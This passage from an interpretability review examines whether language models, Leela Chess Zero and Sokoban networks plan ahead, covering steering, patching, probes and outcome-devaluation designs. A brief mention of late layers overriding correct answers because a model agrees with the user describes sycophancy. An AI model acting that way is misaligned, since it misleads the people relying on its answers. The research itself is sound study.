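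*What's the plan?* addresses the narrower objection that, if all the words in a rhyme family ended in the same token, steering might only have swapped one token for another. Most of the rhyming words are single tokens, and the results barely changed when the researchers used only first lines that ended in a single-token word. This shows that the effect does not depend on shared spelling, but a remembered sound could still explain it.

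Steering at the line break is better evidence because it leaves the word "brick" intact. Gemma 3 27B could still rhyme with "brick", but it usually produces the rhyme introduced by steering. The information at the line break also seems to be there to prepare for the next rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when no more rhymes were due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at any line break.

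Even so, the information that the five heads in Gemma 3 27B carry from the last word to the line break may be only a copy of the sound to match. Ma and Rui's prompts already contained the first three words of the second line, and they measured only how that line ended, so their experiment doesn't show whether the model wrote the line to lead up to a particular word.

*What's the plan?* reports that Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when later tokens were blocked from attending to either the line break or the last word. It failed only when attention to both was blocked.

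Steering between two words that rhyme with each other can distinguish a planned word from a remembered sound. *What's the plan?* reports such an experiment with "light" and "night", using a first line that ended in "tight". Steering at the line break changed the probability of the intended word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B.

This change is some evidence that Gemma 3 27B represents more than a sound at the line break, because a sound alone cannot explain it. But the researchers computed the steering vectors from a handful of first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other. So the vectors may have changed the topic, for example from brightness to darkness, and the topic may have made one word more likely.

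### The words before the rhyme

The remembered-cue objection is weaker against the regeneration test, which in its basic form involves no steering. If a model ignored the rhyme until the last word, the rest of the line should contain no trace of it, unless the two lines share a topic. For example, a first line that ends in "night" may lead to a second line about the moon, which could easily end in "light" by coincidence.

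The steered version of the test partly controls for this, because the first line's text stays the same while the rhyme changes, but lines from different rhyme families may also differ somewhat in topic. The finding that the rhyme affects some of the preceding words is still well supported.

The test doesn't show when that influence begins. The words "sun and" are enough to make "rain" likely, so a model could write most of the line without regard to rhyme, look up the sound a few words before the end and choose a familiar phrase. Gemma 2 9B seems to do something like this. In four couplets that the researchers examined closely, two attention heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the steering effect at a point where the wording changed. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influence the output only towards the end of the second.

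The evidence in *What's the plan?* supports the claim that language models of many sizes adjust the last part of a line to suit its rhyme, but it does not establish that they all choose a rhyme before starting the line. For most of the 23 models, the main evidence about the start of the line comes from steering at the last word, which would work whether or not the model had a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen seem to contradict even the modest claim, since their steered lines did not make the new rhyme easier to reach. But in their test, the model still had the first line in its context, and they kept steering the model while it produced the last word. It could have retrieved the new sound then and found a rhyme for almost any line, which would hide small differences in how well the lines set up the rhyme.

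When they stopped steering, the model restored the original rhyme almost every time from the original line, but only about 60% of the time from the steered one. They point out that the first figure is too high because they had selected couplets that the model had rhymed correctly. The rest of the gap could reflect preparation for the original rhyme. Repeating the test on the same lines with the first line of each couplet deleted, as in *What's the plan?*, would help settle whether it does.

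### Articles and verbs

The evidence for planning is stronger over very short distances. Hanna and Ameisen showed that features for "accountant" help Qwen-3 models choose "an", although only the 14-billion-parameter model did so reliably. One might object that the network treats "an accountant" as a single word, in which case choosing "an" would not require planning.

They respond with a second task that uses sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model has to calculate that one dog remains before it can choose "is" instead of "are". Models with at least 8 billion parameters always chose "is" when it was correct. Smaller models often produced text like "there are 1 dog", so they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb.

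In the article task, the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models had far fewer active features for the planned word when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". At least some of their failures therefore came from representing the word too weakly in advance.

The ability varies across languages. In Spanish, the models correctly chose the feminine article "la" less than 60% of the time, and few features for the coming noun were active. In Chinese, a measure word goes between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Hanna and Ameisen swapped the features for the planned noun between ten Chinese sentences, which produced the expected measure word in at most 52% of cases. They think models learn to plan for one task at a time, starting with those that matter most for predicting text.

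*What's the plan?* reports that steering affected the choice of article in all 23 models, including the smallest. For example, steering from questions about an eye towards questions about a heart made "an" less common and "a" more common. This seems to conflict with the finding that the two smallest Qwen-3 models always wrote "a", but the questions in the steering experiment followed two solved examples, one with each article, and the researchers had kept only questions that small models could usually answer. They also measured how often each article appeared, not how often the model chose the right one.

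Steering at the end of a question may also change the information the model retains about the question. But the answer is not in the prompt, so if the article changes to suit a new answer, the model must have some information about that answer when it writes the article. This is backward planning over one word, regardless of when the model worked out the answer.

A small experiment tested Gemma 3 27B on questions about how many objects remained, where the answer was 1 or 3. On one question whose answer was 3, steering at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. Simply adding "is" to the prompt never produced "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb.

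The average results were much weaker. Steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases. It never changed the answer from 1 to 3, although it changed the verb about half the time. The steering may also have altered the model's record of the numbers in the question, which would change the answer without replacing a plan.

### Planning and improvisation in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, proposed a test that researchers can use on any text, not just rhymes. They looked for sparse-autoencoder features that meet two criteria:

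- **Future-token encoding:** the feature directly promotes a token that the model will write later. The researchers convert the feature's direction into a score for every token in the vocabulary and check whether the later token is near the top.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an early position changes the next token and at least one token in between, and the later token disappears from the output.

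The model is planning if one feature meets both criteria. It is improvising if features that promote the later token matter only immediately before the model writes it. The researchers did not classify cases where the token already appeared in the prompt or where subtracting the feature produced nonsense.

They applied the test to Gemma 2 2B. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so 100 tokens of text would give about 42 million candidates to check. They therefore began with the 20,000 to 30,000 that best explained the model's next token.

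Given the carrot couplet, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria, and the features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last word. Nainani and colleagues conclude that Gemma improvised a rhyme that Claude had planned. The result comes from a single couplet, and the autoencoders may have missed a relevant feature, but it fits the other evidence from small models.

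For code, the researchers tested the instruction-tuned version of the model on 60 basic Python problems that it could solve. It planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fell into neither group. The researchers found no clear rule for when it planned and when it improvised.

The most convincing example is a problem about arranging digits to make the largest possible number. The model's solution began with "digits.sort()", which sorts the list. Just before the model wrote "digits", a feature in layer 17 was already promoting "sort". When Nainani and colleagues subtracted that feature, the model began with "max_num =" instead, never sorted the list and failed the problem's tests. The model seems to have written "digits" because "sort" was to follow, which is similar to writing "an" because the next word will be "accountant".

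Their other examples are weaker. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by the second value, which has index 1 in Python. A feature that promoted "1" was active at "sorted", and without it the model closed the bracket before specifying a sort key. But the feature may have been a record of the instruction to sort by the second value. The rule about tokens in the prompt does not cover this case, because the instruction used the word "second" instead of the digit "1".

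Another problem asked for the nth tetrahedral number, which is n(n+1)(n+2)/6. The researchers traced the plan to write the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instruction. An autoregressive model processes "find" before it has read what it must find, so its state at that word cannot contain a plan for this formula. Subtracting the feature still ruined the solution, which shows that a feature can meet both criteria without being part of a plan.

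The base version of Gemma 2 2B, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 of the Python problems on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. On the tetrahedral problem, the base model had a feature for "2" and a competing one for a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign feature, the model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves a model's choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan. *What's the plan?* similarly found that instruction-tuned models score higher on its planning measures. The Python comparison is less clear, because the problems were chosen from those the tuned model had solved, and the 13 planning problems may have been harder.

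## Lookahead in chess and Sokoban networks

Board games are a good place to look for lookahead because a chess puzzle has one winning first move, and a chess program can check the moves that follow. Many endings can suit a couplet, so it is harder to say which later word a model should have represented. The most detailed studies examine Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, and small networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

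### How these networks differ from language models

Leela normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. To study the network by itself, researchers remove the search and let the network choose a move in a single forward pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network still plays well this way, with a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

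The network is a non-autoregressive transformer with 15 layers and roughly 100 million parameters. It receives the whole board at once, with each of the 64 squares as a token, and every square can attend to every other. It outputs a probability for each legal move.

It also learns from a different kind of target. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how Leela's training games come from an engine that plays against itself and chooses its moves by tree search. The search follows many lines of play from the current position. At each point it takes the move with the highest value of

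Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

where P is the probability the network gives the move, N is how often the search has already tried it, Q is the average result so far, and c sets how much the search explores. "Total visits" counts all the moves from that position. Moves that lead to good results get more visits. The network then learns to predict each move's share of the visits, so if the search spent 700 of 1,000 visits on one move, the target for that move is 0.7.

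Each target therefore summarises the result of a lookahead search. The network also never receives the correct later moves as input, so it can't use the Clever Hans cheat. Finding lookahead in Leela shows that a transformer can learn it, but not that next-token training would produce it.

The Sokoban networks are even less like language models. They are recurrent, so they carry a hidden state from one step of the game to the next. The main one has only 1.29 million parameters in three layers, and it runs these layers three times before each action. It learns by trial and error, receiving 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, 10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. Because its hidden state persists, it can build a plan over many steps, so the length of its plans is weak evidence of how far a language model can look ahead in one forward pass.

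### Future moves on the board

In one of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues use, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. Each player's turn counts as one move here, so the checkmate is the third move. A player who ignores it sees only that the first move loses a knight.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles of at least three moves. They removed those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and those that Leela itself failed to solve, leaving 22,500. In 83% of these, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The results are weaker where the two squares differ, so they apply to Leela's most tactical play, not its play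 in general.

For activation patching, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece. They selected changes that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied the activations for one square at a time from Leela's run on the altered position into its run on the original.

The square where the third move lands was unusually important. Replacing its state in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

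In later layers, the landing square of the first move becomes the important one. One attention head in layer 12 helps explain the shift, because it often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect.

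Other heads seem to work out what the third move would achieve. Leela has heads that follow how particular pieces move, such as by attending to the squares a knight could reach. When a puzzle's third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from reading the square where the rook would land, except for the connection to the square it came from. Doing the same for each type of piece lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

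A probe on Leela identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for probes on an untrained copy of the network. The probe was given the first move's square, and the puzzles all had a single best line and had been solved by Leela, so its accuracy would probably be lower on ordinary positions. The patching results are better evidence that Leela uses this information.

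### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth turns. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and at the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still above that of probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle, but the size of the effect depended on which moves landed on the same square.

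The head in layer 12 also carried information back from the fifth move. It responded most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, whether at the start of the line or later. It mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in the other puzzles. These regularities could reflect a general method of looking ahead or a set of learned tactical patterns, and Cruz says the experiments are not enough to determine which.

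Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle. Cruz also assembled 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which Leela chose about half the time. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move. The network therefore represents later moves from two different lines in the same forward pass.

Leela could produce this result by evaluating each line separately, without comparing the two. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1, so if two moves share nearly all of the probability, anything that lowers one move's share will raise the other's.

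### A plan inside a Sokoban network

Bush and colleagues looked for a plan in a Sokoban network by fitting probes to its hidden state at each square of the board. One probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Another did the same for the player's path. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

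In some examples, the arrows first traced a short, blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the network ran its layers 15 more times and the probes' predictions of its eventual moves kept improving. During training, this plan representation appeared at about the same time as the network's ability to solve more levels when given extra time.

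Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the hidden state to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. An intervention counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates in percent, with random vectors of similar size for comparison:

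| Route changed | Vector | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | From probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's | Random | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's | From probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's | Random | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

These levels were simple and made by hand. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) used difficult levels from a standard collection. Its probe predicted box movements 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. Changing the hidden state to redirect a box worked in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82% when success in any of the three other directions counted, provided the push did not obviously get the box stuck. The network tended not to follow a redirection that would ruin the level, and it often returned to a better plan once the intervention stopped.

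Taufeeque and colleagues found that the Sokoban network sometimes walks the player in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. They think the network learned during training to delay until its plan is ready. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps. On hard levels, the plan was worse than usual when a cycle began, with an F1 score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments. It then improved about 60% faster per step than at other times.

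These figures alone don't show that the cycles help the network plan, because a network with a bad plan might also wander aimlessly. But further experiments suggest that the delay does help. Making the player wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early cycles. When individual cycles were replaced with the same number of waiting steps, the player then followed its original path for 30 steps or more in at least 60% of levels. And in new networks trained with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced many of the steps spent walking in circles.

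### How the plan grows

A year later, the same group traced much of this process to individual weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that the network stores its plan in what they call path channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers with one entry per square, and most path channels stand for one direction. A high value in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will later go right. The network builds a route roughly as follows:

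1. It activates a few squares next to each box and each target.
2. Each time the layers run, it extends these fragments, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route that leads nowhere and erase it, which lets another route take over.
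4. If two directions are active on the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both routes were active in the network at first, but one disappeared within a few steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active, so these connections make the network settle on one route.

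To test whether the channels hold the plan, the researchers erased the information the channels carried over from the previous step but let the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The researchers also used their account of the mechanism to improve the network, which was trained on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the plan-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

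This group's two studies differ on how the network selects a route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that the network does not search in the sense of generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. In 2025, the group found competing routes and likened the channel values to estimates of how good a move is. But those values don't reflect a route's length. Shorter routes tend to win because the fragments from the box and the target meet sooner, so it is debatable whether the network selects routes by outcome.

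### Puzzles that Leela solves and then loses

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela got right, while Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens inside the network when it gets one wrong. They used a version of the logit lens, which shows what the network would output if it stopped at an earlier layer. For each layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part of the network that chooses moves.

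The moves obtained this way get better with depth, but not steadily. In a tournament between versions of the network that stopped at different layers, the version that stopped after layer 5 had a rating of 993, and the one that stopped after layer 10 had a rating of only 1082. The version that stopped after the second-to-last layer reached 1670, and the full network reached 2268. The ranking of moves also changes a lot between layers. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move was a capture in the early layers, then a losing queen check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice.

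Sometimes the network ranks the winning move first in a middle layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. Using the same kind of filtering as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to give each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50% once the correct first move had been played, so in every forgotten puzzle the network could complete the combination but did not choose the first move.

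The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles and ends in checkmate in 45.6%. About half of these checkmates are mates in two, as in the puzzle with the knight on g6. The network chooses a quiet move in 68.3% of all the forgotten puzzles.

In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last layer's attention, and only the final MLP displaced it. This suggests that its ranking was not just luck, though with 15 layers the right move might rank first in one of them by chance.

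### Lookahead in the forgotten puzzles

A natural explanation is that Leela failed to look ahead in these positions. To test this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Leela gives the correct move some probability even when it plays another, so they could measure whether an intervention lowered that probability.

The results on the forgotten puzzles closely resembled those on solved puzzles. The third move's square was again unusually important in the middle and later layers. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 that carries information back from that square lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles, although probes on an untrained network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles. By the researchers' criterion,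 lookahead was present in 85.9% of the puzzles they could test with patching.

It is harder to show that lookahead caused the network to rank the correct move first. Among 2,068 puzzles where lookahead was present and the correct move still led in the second-to-last layer, cutting that connection removed the move from the lead in 29.9%. Also cutting a similar connection in layer 13 raised the share to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for control connections. These are minimum figures, because the information can travel by other routes. Still, a rule of thumb such as "try every check" may have produced some of the forgotten solutions.

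Leela has a second output, the value head, which estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. This sounds as if the network knew the answer and ignored it, but the value head reaches these verdicts in separate forward passes, after someone has played each move. Its estimates at the puzzle itself are quite different, as this table of averages in percent shows:

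| Estimate | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Win, before any move | 21.6 | 63.0 |
| Draw, before any move | 42.1 | 21.6 |
| Loss, before any move | 36.3 | 15.4 |
| Win, after the correct move | 75.6 | 88.6 |

So the value head also fails to detect the win before the move is played. The 97.0% figure shows that Leela can evaluate the resulting positions correctly, which is why the full engine can recover from the mistake by playing moves out in its search.

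### A late preference for safe play

Since the network so often replaced sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favoured safety. They measured this with terms from an older version of the chess program Stockfish, which scores a position on features such as the safety of each king. For a feature c, a layer's preference is

preference = Σ P(m) × (c after m − c before m)

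where the sum runs over all legal moves m and P(m) is the probability the layer gives to each. Over 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers leaned towards moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

The researchers then steered the network away from this caution. Using ordinary positions rather than puzzles, they computed the direction in the hidden states that most increases a given preference, and added or subtracted it at one layer. The best setting reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats at layer 13 (counting from zero), just before the final layer. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Random directions had far smaller effects.

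On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same setting solved 519 it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved before. It also solved 34.4% of the puzzles whose solution had not ranked first at *any* layer, so steering does more than uncover solutions the network has already found. Puzzles reward bold moves far more often than ordinary games do, so a bolder network would score better on them anyway. The experiment shows that caution in the late layers keeps the network from playing many winning moves, but the 71.7% probably includes some solutions that steering helped it find.

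When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from Leela's training procedure on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the training target is not the cause of the errors. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move. It seems to have learned a habit that is right in most games and to apply it where it is wrong. The last layer adds about 600 rating points overall, so removing it would be a poor remedy.

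Forgotten puzzles also occur in other Leela networks, including smaller ones. But Sandmann and colleagues tested the cause in only one network and do not know how that network implements its preference for safety.

### What a wrong move says about lookahead

Experiments inside the network show that Leela can usually look two turns ahead on the forgotten puzzles, even though it answers them wrongly. Its answers alone could reasonably suggest that it can't, because a network that misses a mate in two may give the same answer as one that never computed the second move. These results directly support treating a language model's failed plan as weak evidence about its lookahead.

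A working lookahead mechanism also doesn't guarantee the correct move. In the forgotten puzzles, the representation of the third move causally raises the probability of the correct move, unlike the rhymes that probes can read in Qwen3-32B, which are not causally active. But other influences outweigh it. Someone who had confirmed that the mechanism was working, and therefore expected the network to play the correct move, would have been wrong 8,648 times.

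Language models may have similar conflicts. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which a correct answer can be read from a model's middle layers but is overridden in the late layers, because the prompt contains false examples or the model tends to agree with the user. Those studies concern answers to questions, not plans, so they don't show that a language model abandons moves it has worked out in advance.

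Leela's search can try the neglected move and show that it wins, a safeguard that most language models lack. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that such a bias might last longer in a reasoning model. Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model writes during training. If a bias formed earlier steers the model away from the right first step, it will rarely write the solution that would be rewarded.

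## Whether the lookahead found amounts to choosing by outcome

Several networks in these experiments look ahead, but they may not choose by outcome, which would require comparing where different actions lead. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have written a line ending in "rabbit" because it rated that line above one ending in "habit". Or it may have learned to bring up a rhyming word at the line break and then write whatever usually leads up to that word, without rating anything.

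On this rival account, the model represents the future as part of a learned habit. It produces a response that fits situations like those in training, without evaluating the response's consequences.

### How a habit can contain information about the future

Research on reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, offers a precise version of the rival account. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) distinguish predictive models from predictive representations. An agent can run a predictive model forward to work out what would happen. A predictive representation stores the answer to one question about the future, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again.

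The simplest predictive representation is a cached value. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, and adjusts it after every attempt:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − Q(s, a))

Here η sets the speed of learning, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If pressing a lever has usually produced food, the value for pressing will be high. This value contains information about the future but doesn't refer to food, so an agent that picks the action with the highest value doesn't represent what will follow.

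The successor representation stores more. For each situation s, it records M(s, s′), which is how often the agent can expect to reach each later situation s′, with later visits again counting for less. The agent then calculates the value of a situation as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the current reward for reaching s′. This agent doesn't simulate anything when it decides. But it does represent which outcomes follow and multiplies each by its present worth, so it chooses by outcome if it compares its options this way.

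### Making the outcome worthless

Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions from habits with a procedure called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then let it eat until it is full, so that it values food less. They then return the lever but deliver no food, so the rat can't learn anything new from pressing. A rat that presses in order to get food should stop, while one that presses out of habit should carry on. Carvalho and colleagues report that moderately trained rats tend to stop, while extensively trained rats tend to carry on.

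A rat can stop pressing without having simulated the consequences of pressing. To test for simulation, researchers can change where an action leads instead of what the outcome is worth. In one experiment that Carvalho and colleagues describe, people learned two sequences that work like routes through a building. Door A leads through room 3 to room 5, which pays $10, and door B leads through room 4 to room 6, which pays $1.

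People then relearned only the second half of each route, starting from rooms 3 and 4. For some, the two payments had swapped. For others, the payments were the same, but room 3 now led to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Door B had become the better choice in both cases. The table shows which door each kind of agent would pick:

| Agent | Payments swapped | Routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |
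| Successor representation | B | A (wrong) |
| Predictive model | B | B |

The agent with cached values has never seen doors A and B lead to anything new, so its values for them stay the same. The agent with a successor representation still predicts that door A leads to room 5. When the payments swap, it combines that prediction with room 5's new payment of only $1 and switches to door B. When the routes swap, its stored prediction is wrong and it picks door A. People adapted to both changes but did better when the payments had swapped, which suggests that they use a mixture of models and stored predictions.

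### A fair version for a trained network

In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology*, proposed a devaluation experiment for AI agents. They want to know whether compulsive behaviour comes from weak knowledge of outcomes or from habits that are too strong, but their design would also help answer the question here. They have not run it. It has five parts:

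1. Train an agent to earn rewards by responding to cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
2. Make one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent.
3. Test the agent without feedback, so that it can't learn from the test.
4. Check whether it still knows which response earns which outcome.
5. If the network has a separate pathway from cues to responses, silence it and test again. If the agent now stops responding for the worthless outcome, the pathway was overriding what it knew.

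The design also needs a control for a language model's training text. That text describes habits and devaluation, so the model could behave as the text predicts without having the process it describes. Schulz and Scheuber show how easily this can happen, using a published experiment in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after being given accounts of traumatic events and lower again after a relaxation text. They asked three models from other developers what a person would score, and the models predicted the direction and size of both changes.

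They therefore add a "told copy", the same model without the new training but with a description of that training in its prompt. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the description alone is enough to explain the result.

An outcome can be devalued by telling the agent that the reward is now worthless, or by setting the reward to zero in further training without saying so. Telling the agent is the weaker test, because a language model may treat the statement as an instruction to stop. Further training avoids this problem, but it can change the response directly, since the same weights produce everything the network does. A fair test would compare the retrained model with a copy trained for the same number of steps on something unrelated.

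Nobody has reported a test like this on rhymes. Researchers could train a copy of a model on tasks other than couplets, giving no reward for lines about rabbits, and then have it complete the carrot couplet. If "rabbit" and "habit" were still as active at the line break as before, but the model now wrote towards "habit", that would be evidence that it weighs the two endings. If the training had only made "rabbit" less active, the experiment would show no more than suppressing the word does.

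### Offering models outcomes they prefer

The closest published experiment varies what a model stands to gain from doing a task well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven language models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another. They used these choices to rank the outcomes for each model, and the rankings predicted the models' other choices with 94% accuracy on average.

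The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. In each prompt, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won a competition. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the model had ranked that outcome high or low. Three other language models judged the texts without being told which outcome went with each text.

Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), no better than chance. The models could write better when urged to try hard, which produced the winning text 76.8% of the time. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives had no effect compared with a competition that funded nothing.

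This is evidence against the idea that a model's stated preferences drive everything it does. But the models had never learned to write essays to obtain these outcomes, so it isn't a devaluation test. They may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. Consequences did sometimes matter. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the text won only 40.5% of the time against one written with no stated outcome. The models may have been weighing the harm, or training may have taught them to respond badly to any mention of it.

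### What each kind of evidence shows

This table applies the question to the main kinds of evidence about planning:

| Evidence | What the model represents | Does it use this? | Does it compare alternatives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed planning tasks | Sometimes more than its answers reflect | Unclear from the score | Unclear from the score |
| Path-star cheat | The next node on the current arm | Yes | No, it guesses the first node |
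| Tracing from goal to start | Nodes between the goal and the start | Yes in small networks; elsewhere mostly attention patterns | Not usually; it can find the right arm without following the others |
| Rhyme word | A possible ending, or only its sound | Yes in Claude 3.5 Haiku; at the line break, only in some open-weight models | Not shown, though two candidates can be active |
| Chess lookahead | Later moves, sometimes from two lines of play | Yes | Not shown |
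| Written search | Moves and replies, in text | First moves yes, later replies very little | Perhaps one move ahead |

A failed plan may not even show that a model lacked the ability to make a better one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

One measure rescales a model's average score on a task so that 0 is the score from random actions and 1 is the score the model would get by fully using the abilities it showed on separate subtasks. Most models from early 2025 or before scored below 1. For example, they often took too few measurements of a block's height when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. But a high score wouldn't show that a model chooses by outcome, since a model acting from good habits can use its abilities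 just as fully.

A network that traces a path back from the goal comes closer to choosing by outcome than one that uses the cheat. On the path 6, 8, 1, 10, it picks 8 because 8 leads to 10. If the question named a different goal, it would pick a different first node, so in a crude sense it responds when an outcome loses its value. But it can do this without representing where the other arms lead.

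In the rhyme experiments, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", which removed an outcome from the model's hidden states without changing its value. This is more like erasing a rat's memory of food than like feeding the rat until it is full. The model then wrote towards a different ending, which both accounts predict. A model that compares endings would choose the next best one, and a model with a habit would write towards whichever candidate was still active.

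Some small open-weight models seem to choose a rhyme only when they write it, so they have no early representation of an ending that they could evaluate. Jacopin steered these models at the line break across 8,640 lines, and the interventions changed the next token but never changed the rhyme.

### Chess moves that lose to a better position

Leela, a chess network, doesn't always play the move that leads to the position it rates highest, so it doesn't choose by outcome in that simple sense. In nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, its value head rates the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it plays.

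This refutes the simple theory, but it doesn't show that Leela ignores outcomes it has represented. The network didn't have those ratings when it chose, but it did represent the later winning moves, and this had some influence. In one forgotten mate in two, Sandmann and colleagues cut a single connection that carries information about the third move, and the probability of the correct first move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

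The steering experiment in the same study comes closer to devaluation than anything in the rhyme research. It reduced how much weight Leela gave to the opponent's threats, without deleting any future move, and Leela then solved most of the forgotten puzzles. This is roughly what one would expect if Leela chose moves by comparing outcomes and the steering changed how much each outcome counted. However, the steering may just have made Leela more likely to play bold moves in general, which would be a change in habit rather than in how it compares outcomes.

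### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests an agent's behaviour and probes its hidden states. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It received a complete text map of a square grid, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had to move to a goal one square at a time. The researchers used 30 combinations of grid size and wall density, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts per grid.

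The share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore moved towards the goal wherever it was, instead of favouring familiar directions.

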